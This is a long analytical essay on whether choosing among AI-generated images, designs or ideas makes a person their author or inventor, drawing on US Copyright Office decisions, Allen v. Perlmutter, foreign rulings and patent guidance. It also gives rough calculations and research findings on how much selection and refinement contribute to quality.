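Someone who draws a wave decides how high it rises, where it breaks and how thick the line is, while someone who picks one of forty finished drawings accepts all those features at once, including any they never noticed. But artists, photographers and editors also choose among things they didn't make, and people still call them authors of something.

Marcel Duchamp bought an ordinary bottle rack and presented it as art. The idea of showing it as art was his, but a manufacturer made its hooks and rings.

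Photographers don't make what stands in front of the camera either. In 1884 the US Supreme Court considered whether Napoleon Sarony was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde. Covington's *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Sarony's opponents called photography "merely mechanical", and how the Court was open to the idea that an ordinary photograph might lack originality. Sarony won because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. He made each of these choices separately before the picture existed.

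The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over an AI-generated image, cites a 1990 case about a home builder who gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and later approved the finished drawings. The court held that the builder was not an author of the drawings. A client who only picks from an architect's sketches contributes less than the builder did, and so has a weaker claim to authorship.

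An editor who picks sixty poems out of thousands and puts them in order is the author of the selection and the order, which any reader can see in the book, but not of the poems.

Defenders of selection reply that a lot of making is choosing. A poet may write ten versions of a line without knowing where any of them came from, and keep one. If the origin of the line doesn't matter, they argue, it shouldn't matter that the wave in a logo came from a model. Someone with standards saw why one candidate worked and rejected the rest, and without that person the company would have a different logo. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) quotes a publishers' association that compares repeated prompting to an artist who "continues to dab paint on the canvas" until the picture matches the artist's vision. National Law Review similarly points out that many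 artists adopt small random acts as integral parts of their work.

Opponents of the idea that choosing an image makes someone its author can ask the chooser why the second wave in it curls to the left. A painter may have an answer, but the chooser can only say that it curled that way in the image they liked. The choice explains why a company uses the image, but not why the wave has that shape. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, described to the Copyright Office walking into a gallery in search of a painting of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance and finding one that fits, which wouldn't make him the painter. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, two other scholars the Office quotes, add that if adopting a finished work were enough for authorship, copyright would in effect give adopters rights in ideas.

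A painter who keeps a lucky drip differs from a customer who picks a painting in a gallery. The painter responds to the drip with the next stroke, so the painter's decisions build up in the picture, while the customer's leave no mark on it. Selection is therefore closer to authorship when people select smaller things and when each choice limits the next. A designer who keeps a hull line from one candidate logo, finds a wave to go with it and then chooses lettering to suit both has made three choices that anyone can see in the logo. A designer who rejects 299 complete logos and takes the 300th has made many more choices, perhaps with better taste, but nobody can see them in the result.

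### Why prompts alone are not enough in the United States

The Copyright Office examines applications to register copyright in the United States. Before its January 2025 report, it received more than 10,000 public comments, about half of which dealt with whether copyright can protect AI outputs. The report concluded that existing law was adequate and that prompts alone didn't give users enough control to make them authors of the output, given the technology then generally available.

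The argument starts from two Supreme Court decisions. In one, the Court said that an author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression", so having an idea for a picture doesn't by itself make someone its author. In the other, the Court rejected the theory that hard work earns copyright. A work needs very little creativity to qualify, but that creativity must be the author's own.

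The U.S. Copyright Office treats a prompt as a set of instructions. Courts have repeatedly held that someone who describes what a commissioned work should look like, even in detail, isn't its author if somebody else decides how to carry out the description. But people can be authors without doing the physical work. In one case, a man assembled a series of maps and told a printer exactly how to prepare them, and the court treated him as the author because the printer hadn't changed the substance of what he expressed. A user of an image model would be in that position only if the model contributed almost nothing of its own.

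To show how much a model contributes, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a pipe-smoking cat that wears glasses and a robe and reads a Sunday paper, and added a long list of lighting and style terms. Gemini produced a cat with glasses and a pipe, but left out the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, so the model filled these in. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

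The Office treats this variation as further evidence that the user lacks control, but it is less convincing evidence than the gaps the system fills in. Some models let users fix the "seed", the number from which generation starts, and then return nearly the same image each time. Fixing the seed removes the variation without giving the user any more say over the cat's breed. Elsewhere in the report, the Office itself says that authorship depends on how much control the person had, not on whether they could foresee the result.

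The Office also uses control to distinguish the painter Jackson Pollock from a user who revises a prompt and submits it again. Pollock couldn't predict where every splash would land, but he controlled the colours, the number of layers, the depth of texture and the placement of each addition, and used his own body to make them. The Office describes resubmitting a revised prompt as "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the model makes them. It also rejects what it calls authorship by adoption, in which someone becomes the author of an unplanned result by accepting it. It compares selecting from uncontrolled options to tending a living garden, and agrees with a copyright research centre that choosing a single output "is not itself a creative act".

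"Re-rolling" is a fair description of typing "try again". It fits less well when someone works out what went wrong and changes the prompt to fix it, because nothing learned from one roll of the dice can improve the next. The Office would presumably answer that a better instruction is still an instruction. This seems right when the output leaves out half of what the prompt asked for, but it becomes harder to defend as models follow detailed instructions more closely. The Office accepts that better control could lead to a different conclusion, and adds that software that rewrites prompts automatically could reduce the user's control instead.

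It is unclear how much control would be enough. *(Hu)Man VS. Machine (2026)* criticizes the authorities for not saying what threshold of human input they require, though they have been open to registering works that meet it. The Office decides case by case, so its past decisions are the best guide.

### What the Copyright Office does protect

People can claim copyright in work of their own that remains visible in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with rosebuds by hand, then gave the drawing to an image model with a prompt for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. In the result, *Rose Enigma*, the U.S. Copyright Office could still see the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the shape and placement of four leaves. It registered those elements, while Kashtanova disclaimed the three-dimensional rendering, the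 lighting and the shadows. The Office had refused to register *Suryast*, in which software applied the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's own photograph, and the output didn't clearly show that photograph.

Arranging generated material can also count as authorship. Kashtanova had earlier made a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, with pictures from the image model Midjourney. The Office registered the whole book, then learned where the pictures came from and began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova described using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts", but the Office decided in 2023 that Kashtanova hadn't authored the images. It issued a new registration for the text and for the selection and arrangement of the text and images on each page. Legally, Kashtanova resembles the editor with the sixty poems, but also wrote the book's text.

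The registration of *A Single Piece of American Cheese* applies the same idea within one picture. Kent Keirsey, head of the software company Invoke, generated an image and then marked one region after another for the model to regenerate, choosing a result each time. The Office first refused to register the picture but registered it on 30 January 2025, the day after publishing the report. The registration covers the selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated material, so someone else could probably reuse one generated fragment but not the composition.

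This is much closer to painting than to shopping in a gallery, because Keirsey decided where each change would go and kept the earlier ones, although the model still generated every fragment. The Office's report describes a similar editing tool in Midjourney, with an example in which a user marks part of a meadow and replaces the trail with a stream. It says such tools can let users control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements", but whether the result is original enough depends on the case.

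A third possibility is to modify an output afterwards, for which copyright covers what the person added. The ferry company's designer could do any of these things, with different results:

| What the designer does | What US copyright would probably cover |
|---|---|
| Types "Modern logo for a ferry company" and takes the first image | Nothing |
| Revises the prompt 300 times and takes the last image | Nothing in the image |
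| Supplies a detailed drawing of a ferry that stays visible in the result | The visible parts of the drawing |
| Marks and replaces many separate parts of a complicated harbour scene | Possibly the arrangement |
| Redraws the ferry in an original way | The new drawing |
| Lays out a brochure with generated pictures and original text | The text and the layout |

Good logos are simple, which makes them harder to copyright. The Office says that arranging only two or three elements generally isn't enough, so a logo that combines a generated wave, a generated hull and the company's name might not qualify for copyright, however carefully the designer chose them. The company could still protect the logo as a trade mark, which depends on using it to identify the business and not on who drew it.

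### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen is asking a federal court in Colorado to overturn the Office's decision on a picture he made by repeated prompting. The picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, describes starting with an idea of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in a grand theatre. He typed a prompt into Midjourney, waited about a minute for four images, worked out which instructions the model had followed, and then reworded the prompt. He did this 624 times. With an average of ten minutes to review each set, he puts the total at 114.4 hours:

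624 × (1 + 10) = 6,864 minutes

Allen then enlarged the image he had chosen and edited it in Photoshop. He applied for copyright in September 2022 without mentioning AI, but the picture had been in the national news, and the Copyright Office asked how he had made it. The Office refused registration that December and twice more in 2023. Allen sued in September 2024.

Allen compares himself to a film director whose cameraman keeps getting the shot wrong, and notes that the record for retakes of a scene with dialogue is 148. He says that after each output he decided what to keep, remove or add, and that Midjourney only carried out those creative decisions. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that by August 2025 he was also comparing the software to a camera. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* reports that the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him the following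 month.

In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office instead compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector doesn't become the painting's author, and Allen likewise supplied ideas and approved a result. His 624 prompts show effort, which is legally irrelevant, and the Office argues that they also show a lack of control, since someone in control wouldn't have needed so many.

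The Office relies heavily on Midjourney's instructions to users. In them, the company warns that asking for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake, discourages long lists of details, and explains that the model randomises anything left out of the prompt. In one example from the case record, a prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" returned twelve pictures with different shapes, shades of green and eyes. Allen said his prompts covered the subject, tone, colours, composition and style, but the Office points out that he didn't claim to have specified the number of people, the particular dresses or where the light came from.

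The camera comparison isn't enough to support Allen's claim. Sarony arranged what the camera recorded, and nothing in Allen's description of his prompting seems equivalent. Photographers also don't own everything in their pictures. The Office discusses a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders outside a church, in which the court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church. Even if Midjourney were like a camera, Allen would have a claim only to the features he had determined.

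The director comparison is better, because directors do become authors of scenes that other people act and film. But a director can walk onto the set, move a chair and leave it there for the next take. The Office says nothing in the record indicates that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. This leaves out what Allen says he learned by studying how the wording and order of his prompts changed the results. He carried those lessons from each round into the next, though only in his head and in the text of the prompt. In his complaint, he also says that the model sometimes failed to follow parts of his instructions, which supports the Office's position.

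Allen could have strengthened his case by showing how closely the picture followed his final prompt. He refused to disclose the prompts, telling the Office that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick, so nobody can check how many of the picture's features he asked for. A saved prompt and the four images it returned would help to settle this, as would dated sketches, the versions between edits and a file that keeps each change on a separate layer. The Office requires only a brief statement of what applicants contributed and what they exclude, not a full history. But in a dispute, records made at the time are better evidence than a later description, since people can easily come to believe they intended whatever they ended up liking.

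The legal dispute is also narrower than the argument about prompts suggests. The Office told Allen that his edits had added new creative authorship and offered to consider registering them if he disclaimed the image Midjourney generated. He refused and claimed the whole picture. According to the brief, the Office has registered thousands of works created using AI in which applicants claimed only their own contributions. The Office says that if Allen wins, the court can only order it to reconsider his application.

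Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May. The law firm McBrayer had expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year, but the court appears not to have ruled by early December. The ruling may have little bearing on newer tools. The Office notes in its brief that the case doesn't concern models released since early 2025, which let people edit an image in plain English over successive rounds. A person can tell such a model to change only the left-hand singer's sleeve, which Allen couldn't do, although the model still determines what the new sleeve looks like.

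Another case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaves open how much a person has to do to be an author, although it is sometimes taken to have settled the matter. Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and named his software, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that US copyright law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). Thaler did not present himself as the picture's author in that application, whereas Allen claims to be the author himself.

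### Other countries' answers

In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court reached a different result from the US Copyright Office. It held that a man was the author of an image he had made with Stable Diffusion and that copyright protected the image. According to the Copyright Office, the court found that his selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments together showed "intellectual achievements" and personal expression. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

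Both authorities agreed that only a human can be an author, and each considered the work of someone who had used many prompts. The Beijing court treated the prompts and adjustments as signs that the picture reflected the user's personality. In *Zarya* and in Allen's case, the Office asked which features of the picture the prompts had determined. On the Beijing approach, the ferry company's designer might well own a logo after 300 thoughtful prompts and some adjustments.

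Japanese guidance falls between the two. Under it, each case depends on the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection from several outputs, and any later human changes. The guidance doesn't say that choosing is sufficient. Korean guidance is closer to the American position, since someone who modifies an output gets copyright only in the part they changed, or in a creative selection and rearrangement. Most European Union member states told the EU's Council in 2024 that AI-generated content may qualify for copyright only if the human input in the creative process was "significant". A Czech court held that year that an AI tool can't be an author.

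British law, as the Office described it in January 2025, could assign authorship without deciding whether choosing an output makes someone its author. A 1988 statute covers computer-generated works that have no human author. It treats as their author whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", and protection lasts for 50 years. It was unclear how the rule applied to modern AI, and the government was consulting on it. Under such a rule, someone might own a logo that nobody had shaped, because they had set up the process that produced it.

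### Whether recognising a good output makes someone an inventor

Copyright doesn't protect the way a useful object works, so the engineer who wants exclusive rights in the bracket will usually need a patent. A patent application must name the inventor. In the United States, this is the person who conceived the invention, meaning they formed in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Someone who only builds the invention afterwards, or who only has a goal such as a lighter bracket, isn't an inventor.

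The US Patent and Trademark Office revised its guidance on AI-assisted inventions in November 2025. The new guidance treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. Only a human can be an inventor, and the test of conception is the same whether or not that person used AI. Under the previous guidance, from February 2024, someone who merely recognised and appreciated an AI system's output as an invention wasn't necessarily its inventor, particularly if the output's usefulness would be obvious to others in the field. The 2025 guidance withdrew that document, so the ordinary law of conception now applies to such cases.

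The engineer with the optimiser is a difficult case under that law. Before the run, the engineer had the loads, the bolt holes and the metal in mind, but not a bracket with three branching arms. On a strict reading, the engineer had a problem and a method, and the first definite idea of the solution appeared on a screen. On a more generous reading, people have always invented things by studying surprising results from their equipment, and the engineer formed the idea after working out why the three arms carried the load so well and could then describe the invention well enough for someone else to build it.

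The generous reading, that choosing an output can make someone its author, is more persuasive for an engineer who set up the study with a particular mechanism in mind, or who worked out from the result which features mattered and changed the others. It would be hard to justify for someone who sorted forty brackets by weight and sent the lightest to a patent lawyer, because recognising that the lightest bracket is good only requires reading the list of weights.

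Selection is harder to defend as a basis for inventorship in design patents, which protect how a product looks. The test of conception is the same, but the inventor must conceive the appearance itself. A furniture designer who asks an image model for "an elegant chair" and picks one out of forty had no definite idea of its appearance beforehand. Seeing the picture gives the designer that idea, but so would seeing a rival's chair in a shop, and that wouldn't make the designer its inventor. A designer who sketched the curved back, used the model to try different legs and then redrew the joints could point to an appearance they had at least partly conceived. Dated sketches would again be useful evidence.

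### Authors who miss faults

Authorship under copyright depends on originating a work's expressive features, and a fatal flaw can be as original as anything else in a building. An architect who draws every line of a school by hand but forgets the second fire exit is therefore still the author of the drawings. A fire engineer who notices the omission and refuses to approve the drawings is not an author, even if the refusal saves lives.

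Legal authorship is a better sign that someone shaped a design, but it is unreliable for that too. The engineer who moved the bolt holes, corrected the set-up and thickened two arms strongly influenced the bracket, but may own no copyright in it because the changes were functional. Kashtanova has rights in the layout of *Zarya of the Dawn* but not in pictures that took hundreds or thousands of prompts. Under a rule like the British one, someone who never looked at a work can be its legal author.

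Evidence of authorship also differs from evidence of checking. Keirsey's edits, or the layers of a Photoshop file, can show who placed a feature, but not whether anybody looked for a rival's trade mark or worked out the braking load. A firm that keeps every prompt and version to protect its copyright may have a detailed record of how its bracket was designed without any record of a test. To show that the bracket was checked, the firm needs the fresh list of loads and the page of hand calculations, which someone can produce without being an author of the design.

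## How much choosing among outputs can add

Choosing a logo rarely makes someone its author, but it may still get the company a better logo. Two rough calculations show how much selection can contribute. One counts the information in a choice, and the other estimates how much better a chosen design is than one taken at random. Both use illustrative figures that don't describe any real designer.

### The information in a choice

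A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who picks one of N outputs, each equally likely to be chosen, conveys log₂ N bits, so picking one of four conveys 2 bits and picking one of forty conveys about 5.3. These are maximums, and a manager who nearly always takes the first image conveys less because the choice is easy to predict.

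If Jason Allen had picked one of four images after each of his 624 prompts, his choices would have conveyed at most

624 × log₂ 4 = 1,248 bits = 156 bytes

The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated long ago that English text carries roughly 1 bit per character, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) supports this with measurements from language models. At that rate, all 624 choices convey about as much information as 200 words of writing. A 30-word instruction conveys about 180 bits, as much as 90 choices among four options. Edits also convey information. Clicking on one point in an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels selects one of about a million positions, which conveys 20 bits. People who write detailed prompts or edit the results probably supply only a small part of their information by choosing among outputs.

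The number of bits a choice conveys does not measure how good the choice is. Someone who picks an output by rolling a die conveys as many bits as an experienced art director, and an engineer who may save a life by refusing to release a dangerous bracket conveys at most one.

The count also includes which corner of the screen the chosen image was in, which has nothing to do with the design. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) discusses a formula that leaves this out. It estimates how far someone who always takes the best of n outputs shifts the results away from what the model would normally produce:

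log n − (n − 1)/n

For four outputs this comes to 0.64 in natural logarithms, or 0.92 bits, less than half of the 2 bits in the simple count.

### Attempts to measure human contribution

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, developed a fuller measure, though only for text. It compares how surprising a text is to a language model with and without the person's prompt:

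φ = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

I(y) is the surprise in the text y without the prompt, and I(y | x) is the surprise that remains once the model has the prompt x. If the prompt reduces the surprise from 200 bits to 50, the human contribution is 0.75.

Xie and colleagues had models produce news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. Some prompts contained a complete human draft to polish, while others gave only a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject. The scores for human contribution were highest for drafts, followed by summaries, titles and subjects. Annotators also compared 1,500 pairs of examples whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and their judgments of which involved more human contribution matched the scores 96% of the time.

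This measure leaves out selection. A writer who reads forty drafts and keeps the best is scored only on that draft and its prompt, and may score lower for choosing a draft that the prompt made less predictable. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and editing may be significant creative input, and they warn against equating informational contribution with creativity.

The score is also easy to inflate. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, asked models to write news articles from a title and to include eight random identifiers, such as "PX-7A9-A11". A model can easily predict such a string with the prompt but hardly at all without it, so the string gets almost full credit while adding nothing to the article. Across seven models, including the identifiers raised average scores by 13 to 27 points out of 100. One model's articles averaged 85% human when the evaluation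 included the whole prompt, and 15% when it left out the identifiers. The score also can't show whether a person or another program wrote the prompt.

A simpler approach is to count edits. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of student essays written with ChatGPT, records what share of all additions and deletions the student made. It describes this share as an approximation of editing effort, not a full measure of thinking. A student who chose carefully among ten essays and changed nothing would score zero.

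In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) built an image-editing tool that recorded each suggestion, preview and revision and linked it to part of the picture. Twenty people edited images with it, marked what they and the AI had contributed, and then looked at the record. They credited themselves with directing changes and the AI with determining visual details. Fourteen rated their contribution lower when the AI had suggested what to edit. The record helped people remember things they had forgotten, but it didn't settle who deserved credit, because similar histories could come from someone correcting the AI towards their own idea or exploring the AI's. People can also misjudge their own contribution, but counting their clicks doesn't show why they clicked.

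### How much better the chosen design is

The second calculation concerns quality. Suppose the quality of a tool's outputs follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and someone rates every output and takes the one with the highest rating. Let r be the correlation between the ratings and true quality, so that 1 means perfect judgement and 0 means the ratings have nothing to do with quality. The expected gain over a random pick, in standard deviations of quality, is

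gain = r × m(N)

where m(N) is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For four draws, m is 1.03. The top-rated of four designs is therefore on average 1.03 standard deviations ahead in the ratings, but part of that lead comes from errors in the ratings, and only the fraction r carries over to quality.

| Outputs to choose from | m(N) | Gain for a poor judge (r = 0.3) | Gain for a good judge (r = 0.7) |
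|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.65 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

Given two random designs, the good judge in this table would pick the better one about 75% of the time and the poor judge about 60%. A good judge choosing from four designs gains almost as much as a poor judge choosing from 100, although the poor judge's choice can convey more than three times as many bits. When r is zero, selection adds nothing, however many outputs there are.

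The gain from choosing depends on how much the outputs differ. In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025) had 50 professional artists and 49 other people write prompts for an image model and then pick one of the four results. In one task they had to match a reference image, and in another to get as far from it as possible. The artists' prompts worked slightly better in both tasks, but the artists were no better at choosing. The four images were usually so alike that even an excellent judge had little to gain. The researchers scored success with software that measures image similarity, so the experiment provides little evidence about choosing the most beautiful image.

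The average matters as well as the spread. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas from people and from GPT-4 for products that students could buy for under $50. Potential customers' answers about whether they would buy the products put the AI's ideas ahead on average, and an AI idea was seven times as likely to be in the top 10%. But the AI's ideas were also more alike. If a set of designs is better on average but varies less in quality, the company may end up with a better product while the person choosing contributes less to it. (Terwiesch and colleagues measured how much the ideas differed in meaning, which isn't the same as how much they differed in quality.)

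### Choosing for the wrong quality

An engineer can choose accurately and still end up with a worse bracket. Suppose the engineer takes the lightest of forty. The program lists the weights, so r is 1 for lightness, and the chosen bracket is on average 2.16 standard deviations lighter than a random one. What happens to its fatigue life, meaning how long it survives repeated loading, depends on the correlation c between lightness and fatigue life:

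gain in fatigue life = c × r × m(N)

If lightness and fatigue life are unrelated, their correlation c is zero, and the lightest bracket lasts no longer on average than one picked at random. If lighter brackets tend to fail sooner, perhaps because thinner arms carry higher stresses, c is negative. With c at −0.5, the chosen bracket's expected fatigue life is 1.08 standard deviations below average. The shortfall grows to 1.25 if the engineer chooses the lightest of 100 brackets and shrinks to 0.51 if there are only four. Extra candidates therefore do harm when the engineer chooses for a quality that conflicts with the one that matters, unless the engineer first rules out brackets with too short a life.

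The drone experiment by Xu and colleagues shows something similar with real choices. In all three of their problems, the drone that performed best in the simulator had an unconventional shape. These are the percentages of choices that went to it:

| Drones to choose from | Random choice | Pictures only | Performance figures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 11% | 97% | 64% |
| 8 | 13% | 1% | 48% | 30% |
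| 16 | 6% | 1% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw only pictures did much worse than chance, which is what a negative correlation would produce. In these sets, their preference for conventional shapes led them away from the best drone. For the engineering students, figures had a large advantage over pictures, at 2.3 standard deviations with two drones, 0.9 with eight and 0.8 with sixteen. The same people might have seemed like excellent judges if the best drone had looked conventional.

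### How well people pick the best

The 64% for people who saw both pictures and figures would correspond to an r of about 0.4 if the two drones had been a random pair. But they were far from typical, because the better one could hover twice as long and lift nearly twice as much, and it cost less. The 97% mostly shows that students can read a table, which is useful when the table includes everything that matters. Three fixed sets of drones aren't enough to estimate a general r for engineers.

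Brainstorming research is less encouraging. In *Creativity*, a study of how people select ideas, participants each came up with six solutions to a social problem and chose the most creative, while other people chose from the same six. Neither group's choices were more creative than the average idea. If people's judgments had correlated with the ideas' creativity at even r = 0.3, their choices would have been about 0.38 standard deviations better than average, so the result suggests a correlation near zero.

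Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe note in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, but that earlier research found no link between the number of ideas and the quality of those selected. That also fits an r near zero, since with any positive value a larger set would lead to better selections. In their own experiment, people selected more creative ideas only when the instructions emphasised creativity. One explanation is that people otherwise favour ideas that seem feasible over original ones. They may judge feasibility well but be scored on something else.

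Other evidence suggests that people can recognise originality but don't always choose it. The ARF, an advertising research organisation, describes a study of 49 creative professionals and 65 account executives that found originality "relatively easy to recognize and accept", but people tended to rate their own ideas as more appropriate than outside judges did. Rotterdam School of Management reports research, including a study of 139 people evaluating scholarly ideas, in which expertise helped people recognise novelty but helped less when they were responsible for the decision. A marketing manager who has to defend the logo to a director may similarly recognise the most original candidate but choose a safer one.

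People may also choose too early. *Why The Ideas We Overlook Are Often The Most Creative* (Dean, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Berg found that people often misjudge their most promising early idea because it is still too abstract to show its potential. Berg suggests looking through the top half of a ranked list before dropping any of it. Generated images are less abstract than a one-line idea, so the advice may matter less for them, but keeping several candidates takes little effort.

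How a tool displays its outputs can also affect the choice. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters ranging from sparse to busy and asked which they liked most. People chose one of the two posters in the middle of the range 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. In sets of more similar posters the figure was 34%, but those sets contained extra posters from the middle of the range, so the two percentages are hard to compare. Despite the study's title, the researchers made the posters by hand to control how much they varied. The middle posters may also have been better, since many people dislike both empty and cluttered designs. Without a separate measure of quality, the experiment gives no value for r, but it does suggest that offering companies more varied logos won't necessarily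 lead them to choose more varied ones.

The true quality of a logo is hard even to define. *UI-Bench* (2025), a test of tools that generate apps and websites, cites earlier research in which people agreed only moderately when judging how designs look. A manager's taste can therefore match one group of customers well and another badly, so r depends on whose opinion counts.

These studies don't establish how well professional designers pick the best of a tool's finished outputs. They do suggest that a firm shouldn't assume an r of 0.7 just because the person choosing is experienced. Better judging can also help more than extra candidates. If four poor judges, each with an r of 0.3, make independent errors, their average rating has an r of

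0.3 / √(0.09 + 0.91/4) = 0.53

With 100 logos to choose from, averaging the ratings of four poor judges instead of relying on one raises the expected gain from 0.75 to 1.33 standard deviations. Giving one poor judge 1,000 logos raises it only to 0.97. The four judges have to rate the logos separately, though, and the benefit shrinks if they all favor logos with waves.

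## Whether designers refine generated results or accept them

A designer who only chooses among generated results can do no better than the best of them, so any further improvement has to come from refinement. Designers who refine a result have usually looked at it closely enough to find something wrong with it. It is hard to establish how often designers refine results, because much of the evidence is self-reported.

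The broadest review covers video game development, where generative tools produce images, code and 3D models. *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) combined ten qualitative studies published between January 2020 and June 2025. It concludes that generated outputs need expert work before a team can use them. None of the studies suggested that a tool could produce game-ready work without human revision. Developers described prompting repeatedly to recover what they had intended, and students described routinely editing outputs. Backgrounds needed more correction than characters. Unedited 3D models were rarely usable, although few of the studies looked at 3D.

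Some of this work is selection, since developers more often got an acceptable image by picking from many outputs than by generating a single good one.

Five of the ten studies support the conclusion about expert revision, which rests largely on self-report. Most of the studies used interviews, surveys, forum posts, diaries or teams' accounts of their own projects. Only three added a set task, classroom notes or a researcher who watched people work. Ternar and colleagues found medium to strong weaknesses in more than half of the ten studies, and none of the studies followed the same developers over time. Developers may also have reasons to stress their own contribution. Some artists in these studies worried about losing work to image models, and an artist with that worry may not want to tell an interviewer that a generated background needed no changes.

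### Logs and observations

Logs record what people did without relying on their memory. *Position* (2026), a paper comparing natural and formal languages, describes a 2023 dataset of the successive prompts that people gave Midjourney. Over several attempts, their wording drifted towards terms the model handles well, including "magic words" such as "4k" and "trending" that improve an image regardless of their usual meaning. The paper also cites research in which users begin with a vague request for a cat and end up specifying its colour, pose and lighting. Those later prompts refine particular features of the picture, whereas adding "4k" to the ferry company's prompt would not specify anything about the ferry.

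*Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation* (2025) reports on another set of logs, from about 600 sessions with a prototype image tool. Twenty people reworded their requests round by round to reach a picture they had in mind, and recorded how satisfied they were after each round. They most often needed four rounds (21.1% of sessions).

That peak is some evidence against mere luck. Suppose a user never changes the prompt, and one image in 20 is good enough. A set of four images has about an 18.5% chance of containing a good one (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.185), so this user needs 5.4 sets on average, and the log would show several rounds even though the user refined nothing. But across many such sessions, the most common number of sets would be one, because reaching a fourth set requires failing three times. A peak at four suggests that later rounds were more likely to succeed than the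 first, and that something from one round helped in the next. Part of the improvement may have come from the software, which asks users to clarify ambiguous requests. The task also required people to refine, so we can't tell from it how many would have accepted the first image.

*PromptMap* (2025) describes users developing ideas with image models, for example for a film. They often disliked the latest images and returned to earlier ones. They also studied the earlier images to work out how the model behaved.

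*GenTune* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a small record of designers who, unlike these users, had clients to satisfy. GenTune is an image tool for people who design the settings of games and films. The designer clicks on something in a generated scene, sees which words in the long prompt produced it, and can then change those words or regenerate only that part of the picture. Three professionals, one from a game studio and two from a visual effects studio, used it for three days on commercial projects. Their five scenes took 2, 7, 9, 7 and 12 rounds of four images each, for a total of 148 images.

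One of these scenes mixed Vietnamese rice fields with futuristic machines. The client picked a generated image, then asked for traditional buildings in place of the futuristic ones and a giant armoured robot in place of a person. The designer generated more than twenty images to get the robot right, because the client had already approved the layout and new versions kept changing it. The final image was used directly to set up the 3D scene. The designer thoroughly refined something close to a deliverable, but the client had requested both changes, so we don't know whether the designer would have made them without being asked. A designer whose client requests no changes may well stop sooner.

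### Engineers who hesitate to edit

Engineers, unlike illustrators, have a reason to leave a generated shape alone, because a change made for looks can weaken a part. The best observations of this are a few years old. For *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create*, Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues (2023) recorded people thinking aloud as they used unfamiliar AI tools. Seven designed a mounting bracket for a ship's engine with Fusion's generative design feature, and seven designed a bicycle bottle holder with SimuLearn, a research tool for plastic structures that change shape when heated. Most participants were students, and one experienced engineer did both tasks.

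The seven bracket designers took between 54 and 160 minutes. They knew this type of problem, but only one submitted a bracket that met both the structural and the shape requirements. That designer was a 19-year-old student of architecture and mathematics with no industry experience. Two engineers, each with more than 30 years of experience, met neither set of requirements.

Designers often couldn't tell whether a bump or twist in the metal served a purpose or was a glitch, or which setting would remove it. One didn't feel comfortable altering the shape because it was "optimized for my loads and my material". That reasoning is sensible if the loads are right, but many of the group had entered them wrongly, and this designer's bracket met neither the strength nor the shape requirements. Another designer refined the result by hand, felt more in control and was satisfied with it, but that bracket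 also missed both sets of requirements.

The bottle-holder group quickly learned to adjust the shape themselves and run fast simulations. Many tried the automatic optimisation once, got a poor result and avoided it from then on, which is the opposite of passively accepting the tool's suggestions. One participant gave up after 151 minutes.

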